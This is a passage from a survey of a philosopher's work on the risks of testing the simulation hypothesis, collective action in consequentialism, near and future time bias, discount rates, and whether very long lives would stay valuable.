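As long as *s* and *d* are above zero, they affect the size of this value but not whether it is positive. Someone who gives the simulation hypothesis a one-in-three chance and someone who gives it one in a million should make the same choice, because the probe changes nothing if we aren't simulated. The probe is worth running only if *t* is below *K*/*L*. If termination is 1,000 times worse than the knowledge is good, *t* must be below 0.1%, and few people could be that confident about simulators' motives.

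But a null result may be worth something, because cosmic rays are interesting for other reasons and observatories already measure them. Suppose a null result is worth a hundredth of *K*, termination is 1,000 times worse than the knowledge is good, and *t* is 10%. The probe is worth running if *s* × *d* is below about 1 in 10,000. A physicist who thinks the simulation hypothesis is very unlikely, or who doubts that simulators would use a coarse cubic grid, can reasonably go ahead.

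The probability that we are simulated also matters under Greene's own scientific-conduct premise, because the chance that a probe destroys us is *s* × *d* × *t*. He points out that the risk should seem greatest to the people who take the hypothesis seriously enough to test it. He adds that simulators might reward us for finding out, which could in principle justify a probe, but he knows of nobody who has seriously defended probes on that ground.

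### The warning in *The New York Times*

*Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Greene 2019), published in *The New York Times* on 10 August 2019, gives a short version of the argument with a new analogy. Researchers who test a drug must keep patients from learning whether they are taking it or a placebo. If the patients find out, the trial is pointless and the researchers have to cancel it. Greene argues that researchers who created our universe would likewise need us not to find out that it is a simulation.

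The analogy also fits his point about philosophy. Patients in a trial know that they may be taking a placebo, but this doesn't spoil the results because both groups know it. Readers of Bostrom are in a similar position, since they know only that they may be simulated. Unlike cancelling a trial, though, ending a simulation would kill its subjects. Simulators with spoiled data would have little reason to keep running the simulation, although they might have other uses for the world or moral qualms about ending it.

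Greene writes more firmly in the op-ed than in his paper. In the paper, he calls his conclusions provisional, treats a null result as very weak evidence that we aren't simulated, and says that probes may have negative expected value. In the op-ed, he writes that a null result "will prove nothing" and hopes that nobody ever runs the experiments. He says "one thing is for sure": the results will be either extremely uninteresting or "spectacularly dangerous". His argument supports only the more cautious version, because a discovery is dangerous only if our simulators are of a particular kind.

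### What simulators want to learn

Saad lists awareness of being simulated as one possible trigger for a shutdown, and cites two replies to Greene, one by the blogger Scott Alexander and one by the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham, who also worked with Greene on the Newcomb experiments. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham give a series of arguments, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones fail.

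They begin with the possibility that our simulators are simulated too. If simulations are common enough for us to be in one, there are probably several levels. Say there are *n* levels, counting the basement, and we are equally likely to be at any of the simulated ones. The chance that our simulators live in the basement is then 1/(*n* − 1), which is 50% for three levels and 10% for eleven. Simulators who suspect they are simulated would be very interested in what happens to a society that finds out. They might even shut down worlds that seemed unlikely to make the discovery.

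Greene's hanging problem is a reason to expect few levels of simulation. But simulators at the basement level couldn't be sure they were at that level, so they might be curious too. Greene's exception covers simulators who want to watch a discovery, and the disagreement is over how common they are. A historian running millions of worlds to study the First World War could be curious about such discoveries and still want most runs free of them.

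Some simulators might not care about human history. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, expects that people who could easily simulate whole universes would create many with different laws, to learn what universes are possible. Beane and colleagues suggest a similar purpose, exploring the roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions that string theory may allow. Simulators with these interests would lose little if some inhabitants discovered that they were simulated. But such a universe would not be an ancestor simulation, and Bostrom says that his method of counting observers is less secure for other kinds of simulation.

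### How much a discovery would change

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham next suppose that simulators care only about what could happen at the basement level. They argue that finding out we are simulated would change ordinary life very little. Greene accepts that most of our beliefs would still be true, and Chalmers argues that life in a simulation could be roughly as good as life outside one. People would still face wars, pandemics and climate change, and a climate scientist would have no new reason to switch fields. Many people, perhaps most, already believe that an agent created the world. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham say it is unclear how much that belief affects behaviour independently of the culture and history that surround religion.

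They are probably right about most people's daily lives, but less clearly right about science and politics. Beane and colleagues say in a footnote that if we had evidence of a simulation, it would be interesting to consider communicating with the simulator, or even controlling the simulation. A civilisation that put serious effort into this could have a very different history from one that never had the evidence.

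Braddon-Mitchell and Latham have an answer even if the effects are large. People at the basement level could also come to believe that they were simulated, because of faulty equipment or a freak event. If a needle on a dial moves because our world is simulated, a similar needle at the basement level could move by accident. Simulators might want to know what would follow from such a mistake, and they could find out by watching a world whose inhabitants correctly discovered that they were simulated.

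This works best for the first few years. Other scientists would repeat the experiment, which would usually expose a mistake but would confirm a true discovery every time. The two histories would then diverge, unless the basement level had a natural grid that misled everyone permanently.

A discovery might also crash the program by pushing it into conditions its designers never tested. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reply that this would be terrible programming, and that a badly written simulation could crash at any time. They see no reason to think probes are especially likely to cause a crash.

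### Faking, editing or stopping

Scott Alexander's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a reply to the op-ed, argues that simulators who noticed a discovery coming could prevent it. They would need something to monitor our world, and a monitor that could follow everything in it would know about the experiments in advance, probably from reading *The New York Times*. It could then correct the anomaly or make the apparatus report the wrong data. The simulators would also presumably be running thousands or millions of other worlds, some of which had already reached this stage. Alexander doubts that they would destroy each one without ever thinking of a fix.

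Greene's usual objection to tampering, the relevance problem, has little force here, because hiding an anomaly makes a simulated world more like the basement level, where the experiment finds nothing. A better objection is that tampering may not be worth the effort. Greene notes that programmers today find it simpler and safer to stop and restart a program than to have it modify itself, although he grants that advanced programmers might work differently. Simulators with millions of runs might also see little reason to save one.

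So the danger comes from simulators who have some check that ends any contaminated run, but who did not foresee this particular test or did not think it worth blocking. Simulators who ignore the simulation won't notice the discovery, and those who watch it closely can prevent it.

Bostrom agrees with Greene that if a test could give clear evidence one way or the other, we should probably not run it, but he doubts that anyone can design one. He expects superintelligent simulators to generate convincing impressions from a rough model of our surroundings, because simulating the whole observable universe on a uniform grid would waste a huge amount of computing power. They could falsify instrument readings and data files, edit the brains of anyone who saw something suspicious, or return to a saved point and run the world again, though this leaves open whether the people in the abandoned run would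 have survived. Bostrom compares trying to hack the simulation to smashing two rocks together to cause a nuclear explosion, which is foolish because it can't work and would be more foolish if it could.

He also says that modern grid methods remove the kind of distortion the cosmic-ray test looks for, and that Beane and colleagues admit this. That overstates their concession, because they make an exception for the limits on particle energy and for the way energy depends on momentum, which are the effects the test uses. Bostrom's point about wasted computing power is the stronger objection.

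Testing would carry no such danger if nobody could simulate us. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimated the energy and power needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that would still match our observations of high-energy neutrinos. Even the low-resolution Earth required astronomically large amounts. Vazza concluded that no universe with the same properties as ours could simulate our universe, however advanced its technology.

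Bostrom replies that Vazza wrongly assumes a complete simulation, when simulators need only make the world look real to the people in it. This reply is less effective against the low-resolution Earth, where Vazza had already reduced the detail, but Bostrom's simulators could still invent the neutrino readings. Vazza's result would also allow for simulators in a universe with very different physics. But those simulators would not be studying their own history by running ours, and Greene's argument depends on simulators who do that. If Vazza is right, the result weakens Greene's warning more than it weakens the general idea that we are simulated.

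### What a tiny risk should count for

The most common reply to Greene is that his argument repeats Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that we should bet on God because doing so has infinite expected value, while not doing so has only finite expected value. Critics object that a person may give God's existence zero probability, that infinite value is incomprehensible or makes the argument invalid, and that there may be other gods, or a God who does not reward people for betting.

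Greene thinks none of these objections applies to his argument. Anyone certain that we aren't simulated already knows how a probe will turn out, so has no reason to run one. The loss from termination is very large but finite. The objection about other gods also depends on infinite value, since any rival possibility that offers an infinite reward will upset Pascal's calculation unless its probability is zero. With finite values, people can argue in the ordinary way about how likely each outcome is and how much it matters.

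Braddon-Mitchell and Latham end, however, with a finite version of the worry about rival gods. If the bare possibility of disaster is enough to forbid a probe, then the bare possibility that our simulators want to see one is enough to require it. A strong precautionary principle would both forbid and require the probe, so we couldn't use it to decide whether to run one.

This symmetry holds only if we know nothing about which possibility is more likely. Let *u* be the chance that simulators would end our world because we failed to make a discovery the probe would have given us. Then *t* becomes *t* − *u* in the earlier calculation, so if termination is 1,000 times worse than the knowledge is good, the probe is worth running only if *t* exceeds *u* by less than 0.1 percentage points. Greene has some reason to think the gap is larger, because simulators who study history need many runs and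 would want most of them undisturbed. Also, if we wait, we can still run the probe later, unless the simulators are impatient, while nobody can reverse a termination. But these considerations apply to a test that would probably reveal a simulation if we were in one. For the cosmic-ray test, *d* is probably tiny, and the ordinary scientific value of the measurements could easily outweigh the risk.

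## Cooperation, time bias and very long lives

Greene argued that Margaret should leave her program alone because her copies have probably made whatever choice she makes. People reason similarly when they see someone drop litter or skip a vote and ask "What if everybody did that?", even though one piece of litter does little harm and one vote almost never decides an election. In *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein (2020) try to incorporate this question into consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong.

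### The free rider and the boycott

Act consequentialism, the standard version of consequentialism, judges each act by its own expected effects. Molly thinks one presidential candidate would do more good than the other, but getting to the polls is a nuisance and her vote is very unlikely to change the result. On this view she may be right to stay home, but if all the candidate's supporters reason as she does, the candidate loses.

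Rule consequentialists judge rules instead. Brad Hooker holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalized it. He sets this majority at 90% rather than 100%, because if everyone internalized the code, there would be nobody to deter and the best code would have no rules about punishing offenders. But the choice of 90% is arbitrary, and Hooker has admitted that this worries him. Michael Ridge proposes averaging a code's value over every level of acceptance, while Dale Miller asks which code it would be best to teach. Greene and Levinstein think these proposals lead away from the original question, which is whether Molly should do her part today, not what to teach the next generation.

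So Greene and Levinstein go back to judging acts and change the decision theory. CDT doesn't help, because Molly's vote doesn't cause anyone else's. EDT does better, because her voting is evidence that people like her are voting, but it also counts irrelevant correlations. Suppose her candidate is likely to win only if a depression is already on its way. Voting for him is then a bad sign, so by EDT she shouldn't do it. EDT also gives her no reason to vote once she is certain that the others will. They therefore use FDT. An agent who follows their "generalized act consequentialism" asks what would happen if everyone who decides in a similar way made the same choice.

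Their example of a collective harm is a mine that makes local people ill. It will close only if enough people stop buying the owner's cola, and because the digging causes the illness, a small drop in sales helps nobody. Jimmy wants a can. Some invented numbers illustrate how the theories differ. Say a can is worth 1 unit of happiness, closing the mine is worth 50 million, and a million people decide as Jimmy does. If they all refrained, the boycott would have a 10% chance of working. Judged by its own effects, Jimmy's purchase gains 1 unit and loses practically nothing. If we judge it instead as the output of a shared way of deciding, buying gains a million units but loses an expected 5 million, so he should refrain. If only ten people decide as he does, refraining loses ten units and achieves nothing, so he may buy the can.

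The verdict therefore depends on how many people count as similar. Greene and Levinstein let ethicists set this parameter to match their moral convictions, and they consider that freedom an advantage. But the parameter looks a lot like Hooker's 90%. If similarity is a fact about how people decide, the theorist should not adjust it, and the true number may be too small to support a boycott. If the theorist adjusts it to get the right answers, the theory no longer explains them. The proposal does respond to changing conditions better than a fixed code does. Under it, taking a pebble from a beach is fine while few people visit and wrong once crowds arrive, and nobody has to teach a generation a new rule.

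Greene has also written about prepunishment, or punishing people for crimes they are predicted to commit. He argues that threats of prepunishment don't deter in the usual way, and that some existing punishments for attempted crimes are in effect prepunishment.

### Near bias and future bias

Free riders gain by leaving others worse off, and in his work on time Greene asks whether people also leave themselves worse off. Near bias is preferring pleasures sooner and pains later merely because of when they occur. It can lead someone to choose a smaller pleasure now over a larger one later. Future bias is preferring pleasures to be in the future and pains to be in the past. Derek Parfit gives the example of a patient who wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, which was agonising because the surgeon couldn't use anaesthetic, and was then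 given a drug to erase the memory, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people would hope to have had the ten-hour operation, because it would be over.

Most philosophers who have considered these biases hold that near bias is irrational but future bias is permissible or even required. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue that this hybrid view is untenable and that anyone who rejects near bias should be neutral about time altogether.

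Greene developed an earlier version of the argument in his dissertation, starting from the reason for rejecting near bias. Thomas Nagel argued that if it is arbitrary to care when a pleasure occurs, it is just as arbitrary to care whether the pleasure is one's own, which most people find much harder to accept. Greene's answer is that prudent people are compensated for what they give up. A child who gives up one marshmallow now for two later eats the extra marshmallow herself, while someone who gives up a marshmallow for a stranger may get nothing back. The objection to near bias is then that it makes a person's own life go worse. If future bias does this too, the hybrid view is hard to defend.

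Tom Dougherty found that it can, indirectly, through risk aversion, even though nobody can trade a past pleasure for a future one. In Greene's variant of his case, a patient knows that she is equally likely to be in situation A or situation B. Someone offers her a blue pill on Monday and a red one on Wednesday.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Pain without pills | 4 hours on Tuesday, 2 on Thursday | 3 hours on Thursday |
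| Blue pill's effect on Thursday | 1 hour less | 1.5 hours more |
| Red pill's effect on Thursday | 1.5 hours more | 1 hour less |
| Total with both pills | 6.5 hours | 3.5 hours |

On Monday A is the worse prospect, so she takes the blue pill to improve it. By Wednesday, Tuesday's pain no longer counts for her and B is worse, so she takes the red pill. She ends up with an extra half-hour of pain either way. Greene doesn't rely on this case. Risk aversion is usually explained by each extra dollar being worth less than the last, but a second hour of pain that hurts as much as the first is just as bad, so the patient must have a less standard aversion to risk in pain itself.

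### The argument from regret

Greene and Sullivan's own route goes through regret, by which they mean only preferring to have chosen differently. Sayid Bnefsi, in *Future Bias and Regret*, sets out the published argument in roughly these steps:

1. It is permissible to avoid an option that you know you will regret in favour of one that you know you will never regret.
2. Future-biased people who do this will put off good experiences for no good reason and accept worse experiences in place of better ones.
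3. It is irrational to act in these ways.
4. Future bias is therefore irrational.

Two cases support the second step. Jack wins a dinner that he can have on any night of the week, and every night is equally convenient. If he has it on Monday, on Tuesday he will wish it were still ahead of him. He can avoid this regret only by waiting until the last possible night. With no deadline and an endless life, he might never have the dinner. Billy can have two cookies now or one later, and he cares nothing for past pleasures. If he eats the two, he will later wish he had the one to look forward to. If he waits for the one, he will never wish he had chosen the two, because that pleasure would already be in the past. So to avoid regret he must choose the one. By the same reasoning, he would have to turn down ten cookies now for a crumb later.

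The argument has a gap, because two things can each be permissible and still be irrational together, like accepting two dinner invitations for the same evening. The premises may show only that it is irrational to combine future bias with avoiding regret. In his dissertation, Greene closed this gap with a stronger first premise, that it is irrational to choose the option you will regret, but this premise is harder to believe.

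Bnefsi reports that Dale Dorsey and Christian Tarsney have questioned the first and third premises. There is a good case against the first. When Billy chooses, both options are in his future, so his future bias gives him no reason to prefer the smaller one. Only a preference he will have for a while afterwards counts against two cookies, and it won't rest on anything new he has learned. Greene supports his premise with an example from Michael Bratman. Ann prefers to have one beer at dinner and read afterwards, but during dinner she always wants a second beer, which would ruin her reading. She should think of how she will feel at the end of the evening. But the preference that passes in Ann's case is her temptation. Billy wants two cookies at the start, regrets that choice for a while, and no longer minds by the end. If the lesson is to resist passing preferences, he should eat both.

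Bnefsi says much the same about Jack, whose regret ends with the week, and thinks that only permanent regret is worth avoiding. The third premise is also weak in Jack's case, because every night is equally good and he loses nothing by waiting until the last one. Only the version without a deadline is absurd. Bnefsi argues that Billy would regret the single cookie too, since he could have scheduled it for even later, and that he should therefore choose the less regrettable option, which is two cookies. This argument works if Billy picks the date, but if the date is fixed and he doesn't care about the past, he won't regret waiting.

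But the problem doesn't arise if Billy's bias is less extreme. Suppose he counts past pleasures at half their value and can have three cookies now or two later. Greene notes that after eating the three, Billy will value them at 1.5 and wish he had the two still to come. But if he waits for the two, he will value them at 1 after eating them, against 1.5 for the three he turned down. He will regret either choice, so the first premise doesn't apply.

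Greene recognises that Billy escapes if the past gradually loses importance. He objects that Parfit's patient would then have to ask how many hours ago the long operation was before knowing which answer to hope for. A fixed discount avoids that oddity, but it must be above 90% for the patient to prefer ten past hours to one future hour.

### Is the past different?

Sullivan's later book, *Time Biases*, bases neutrality on two principles, which a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes. The first is that a rational agent prefers "that her life going forward go as well as possible", and the second is that her preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences. The first counts against near bias but doesn't cover the past, so the case against future bias needs the second. A defender of future bias will deny that the difference between past and future is arbitrary. Christopher Heathwood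 thinks it perfectly reasonable not to care about a past pain, because it's over.

Greene tries to explain this conviction away. Near bias may be a rough way of allowing for the greater uncertainty of distant events. Future bias may be a rough way of attending to what we can control, since dread helps an animal avoid a coming injury but not a past one. Feelings that evolved for these purposes can mislead. Someone who sensibly books a dental operation for tomorrow may be relieved when the dentist postpones it for a year, but the relief doesn't show that the booking was a mistake.

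Greene separates time from control with the example of Ben, a prisoner whose guards torment him daily. Each day God offers to change the past so that Ben didn't suffer yesterday, in return for slightly more suffering today. Ben refuses because yesterday is past, and so he suffers terribly every day. If his refusal seems foolish, perhaps we care about control and not about time as such.

However, a pain that God can still remove isn't over in the ordinary sense. Parfit's patient can't control which operation is his, yet most people still hope it is the past one. Greene has to explain this hope as a useful habit applied where it has no use, while a defender of future bias can accept it as rational. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others aren't. That is a problem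 for the hybrid view even if the argument from regret fails.

### What surveys can settle

Greene's dissertation also draws on an experiment by researchers at Harvard. Participants imagined doing a boring data-entry job either a month from now or a month ago, and said what fair pay would be. They wanted 60% more for themselves if the job was in the future, but recommended the same pay for other people whenever the work took place. Greene concluded that we are neutral between past and future when our own anxiety isn't distorting our judgement.

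His later experiments with Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton complicate this. The four found that people are neutral about someone else's experiences only when that person is a random stranger they know nothing about, and that people prefer more pain in the past to less in the future, as Parfit's example suggests. In *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Events*, Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021) studied near bias in both directions and found significantly less time bias about events that aren't experiences, such as a friend talking behind one's back. Most participants in the Newcomb experiments didn't have the bias. Its cause is also unsettled. *Bias Towards the Future* (Greene, Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2022) describes research into whether people have it because they can't affect the past, because of what they believe about time, or because of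 how time feels.

Such results can undermine a premise of an argument about time bias. Some philosophers have argued that future bias is irrational because people have it about their own pleasures and pains but not about other people's, and that argument fails if people don't have this pattern of preferences. But a survey can't show that a preference is rational, however common it is. Most philosophers in this debate, for example, think that near bias is both widespread and irrational.

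### A discount rate of zero

Economists describe near bias with a discount rate *D*. A pleasure of size *V* that is *i* days away is worth *V*/(1 + *D*)ⁱ now to an exponential discounter and *V*/(1 + *Di*) to a hyperbolic one. If *D* is 2, two cookies tomorrow are worth 2/3 of a cookie today under both formulas, so both discounters would rather have one cookie today. If both options come a week later, the exponential discounter still prefers one cookie in seven days to two in eight. The hyperbolic discounter values the one at 1/15 and the two at 2/17, so she prefers to wait for two, but when the week is up she will prefer the one.

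Economists usually call this change of mind irrational and allow exponential discounting. The philosopher Craig Callender allows both. Greene (2021), in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees that if people may discount at all, they needn't do so exponentially, but he thinks the only rational discount rate for pleasure or welfare itself is zero. An investor may still discount money, because money earns interest.

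Callender objects that nobody prefers a pleasure sooner purely because it is sooner. People also have other reasons, because they expect to age and die and everything they know decays. Greene replies that if nearness is an arbitrary reason for a preference, it is still arbitrary when people have other reasons too. Similarly, someone who chooses a fish and chip shop partly because it is more likely to give her food poisoning isn't rational just because the shop is also cheaper.

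This reply is sound, but it doesn't show that nearness is arbitrary. Greene says that a near-biased person prefers a life that is worse by her own standards. Someone on Callender's side can accept that description and see nothing irrational in the preference, since the near-biased person gives up some pleasure to have the rest sooner. As Greene recognises, the dispute depends on whether we can ever criticise the content of a preference or only its consistency with other preferences. He thinks that if we can ever criticise a preference for its content, we should criticise this one.

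This leaves open how much weight future generations should get. A person who waits for the second cookie gets to eat it, but someone who makes sacrifices for people in the year 2400 gets no such compensation. In *Social bias, not time bias* (2024), Greene argues that near bias is the wrong model for such choices, because it concerns people's own experiences and their wait for them, which ends at death. He suggests that people care less about later generations because they feel socially distant from them. Cleopatra might give up a dessert to save a future queen but not a future commoner, and it would hardly matter to her whether the commoner lived in 1522 or 2022.

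Greene considers discounting by date arbitrary here too. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today would count as much as about 300 million deaths 400 years from now. He thinks social closeness is a less arbitrary reason to favour some people over others, but he doesn't conclude that we may neglect later generations. Economists who want to give later generations equal weight can reject this social bias instead of time bias, and he suggests this would connect their debate with the one about giving to distant strangers today.

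### Boredom, death and value

If a person is neutral about time within her own life, it matters whether more life would be good. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a very long life would become unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. At 342, she is bored and has lost what Williams called categorical desires, the desires that give a person reason to go on living. Williams held that a person survives only while her character stays the same, and that only a limited range of experiences suits any one character, so someone who lives long enough will exhaust them.

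In *Value in Very Long Lives*, Greene (2017) first questions whether boredom is inevitable. Doctors already treat anxiety and depression by changing the brain, and nobody thinks a patient who recovers is a different person. If mental states depend on physical ones, future medicine could in principle treat boredom the same way. Williams would have to show that actually becoming bored is essential to remaining the same person, and Greene finds no good argument for that.

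He also thinks Williams overlooked forgetting. A restaurant meal can be fresh and exciting the second time if the diner doesn't remember the first. Greene imagines people whose memories, like ours, are fairly accurate about recent times and slowly fade, so that nothing need ever seem repeated, even in an endless life. He recommends leaving a few hundred years between very similar experiences. This assumes that boredom depends on remembering earlier occasions. Tastes and habits can outlast memories of the experiences that formed them, and a person might tire of restaurants without remembering any particular meal. She would then need the medicine as well.

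In a different objection, Samuel Scheffler argues that we value things against a background of limited time, and that immortals couldn't have ideas like loss, danger or even health. Greene replies that immortals who didn't know the future could feel as if they might die, but he grants that this false impression may not be enough to make their valuing appropriate. His main answer is that time can be scarce without death. Someone might live an ordinary life and then, instead of dying, enter a machine that gives her endless pleasure. If she thinks life outside the machine matters more, her time for it is scarce. Permanent euphoria also seems no worse than permanent nothingness, so it is hard to see why euphoria would ruin the value of the life before it. Immortals could also devote themselves to people with short lives. Niko Kolodny adds that small children care intensely about many things with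 little grasp of their own mortality.

Greene lists near bias as another source of scarcity, since an immortal who cared nothing for anything more than a thousand years away would plan much like someone with a thousand years to live. Although he criticizes near bias, Greene allows a very slight amount of it in an endless life. Otherwise, a perfectly neutral immortal whose savings always grow would always do better by waiting, and so would never spend them or enjoy anything. He calls this his only reservation about neutrality. The concession also weakens his use of Jack's endlessly postponed dinner against future bias. Jack postpones dinner forever only if he is future-biased and has no near bias at all, so a slight near bias would also get him to eat.

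### Who enjoys the extra centuries?

If the person forgets everything, the extra time may benefit someone else. On the strictest memory theory of identity, a later person is the same as an earlier one only if the later person can remember the earlier one's experiences. David Lewis suggested that what looks like one very long life, such as Methuselah's, might contain many people whose lives overlap. If memories last a century, none of these people lives much longer than we do.

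Greene replies that most theories of identity are less strict. Some require only bodily continuity. Others require a chain of memories in which each stage remembers the one before, and gradual forgetting doesn't break that chain. Lewis himself counted psychological connections besides memory, so a lasting character could help preserve a person's identity.

That may answer the question of identity, but Williams also required that the future life be suitably related to the aims that make someone want to survive now. He used this condition to reject a series of lives with a complete loss of memory between them, and gradual forgetting eventually has the same result. A woman who wants to live so that she can finish a book and see her children grow up has good reason to want the next fifty years, but no obvious reason to want a century in which she will remember neither the book nor the children.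 Greene can reply that she will always have some project under way and so will never have a reason to stop. This makes each extension worth wanting when it comes, but it doesn't give her a reason now to want the distant centuries. To supply that reason, Greene needs his claim that pleasures count equally whenever they occur in a person's life, which someone who agrees with Williams about what makes survival worth wanting will not accept.
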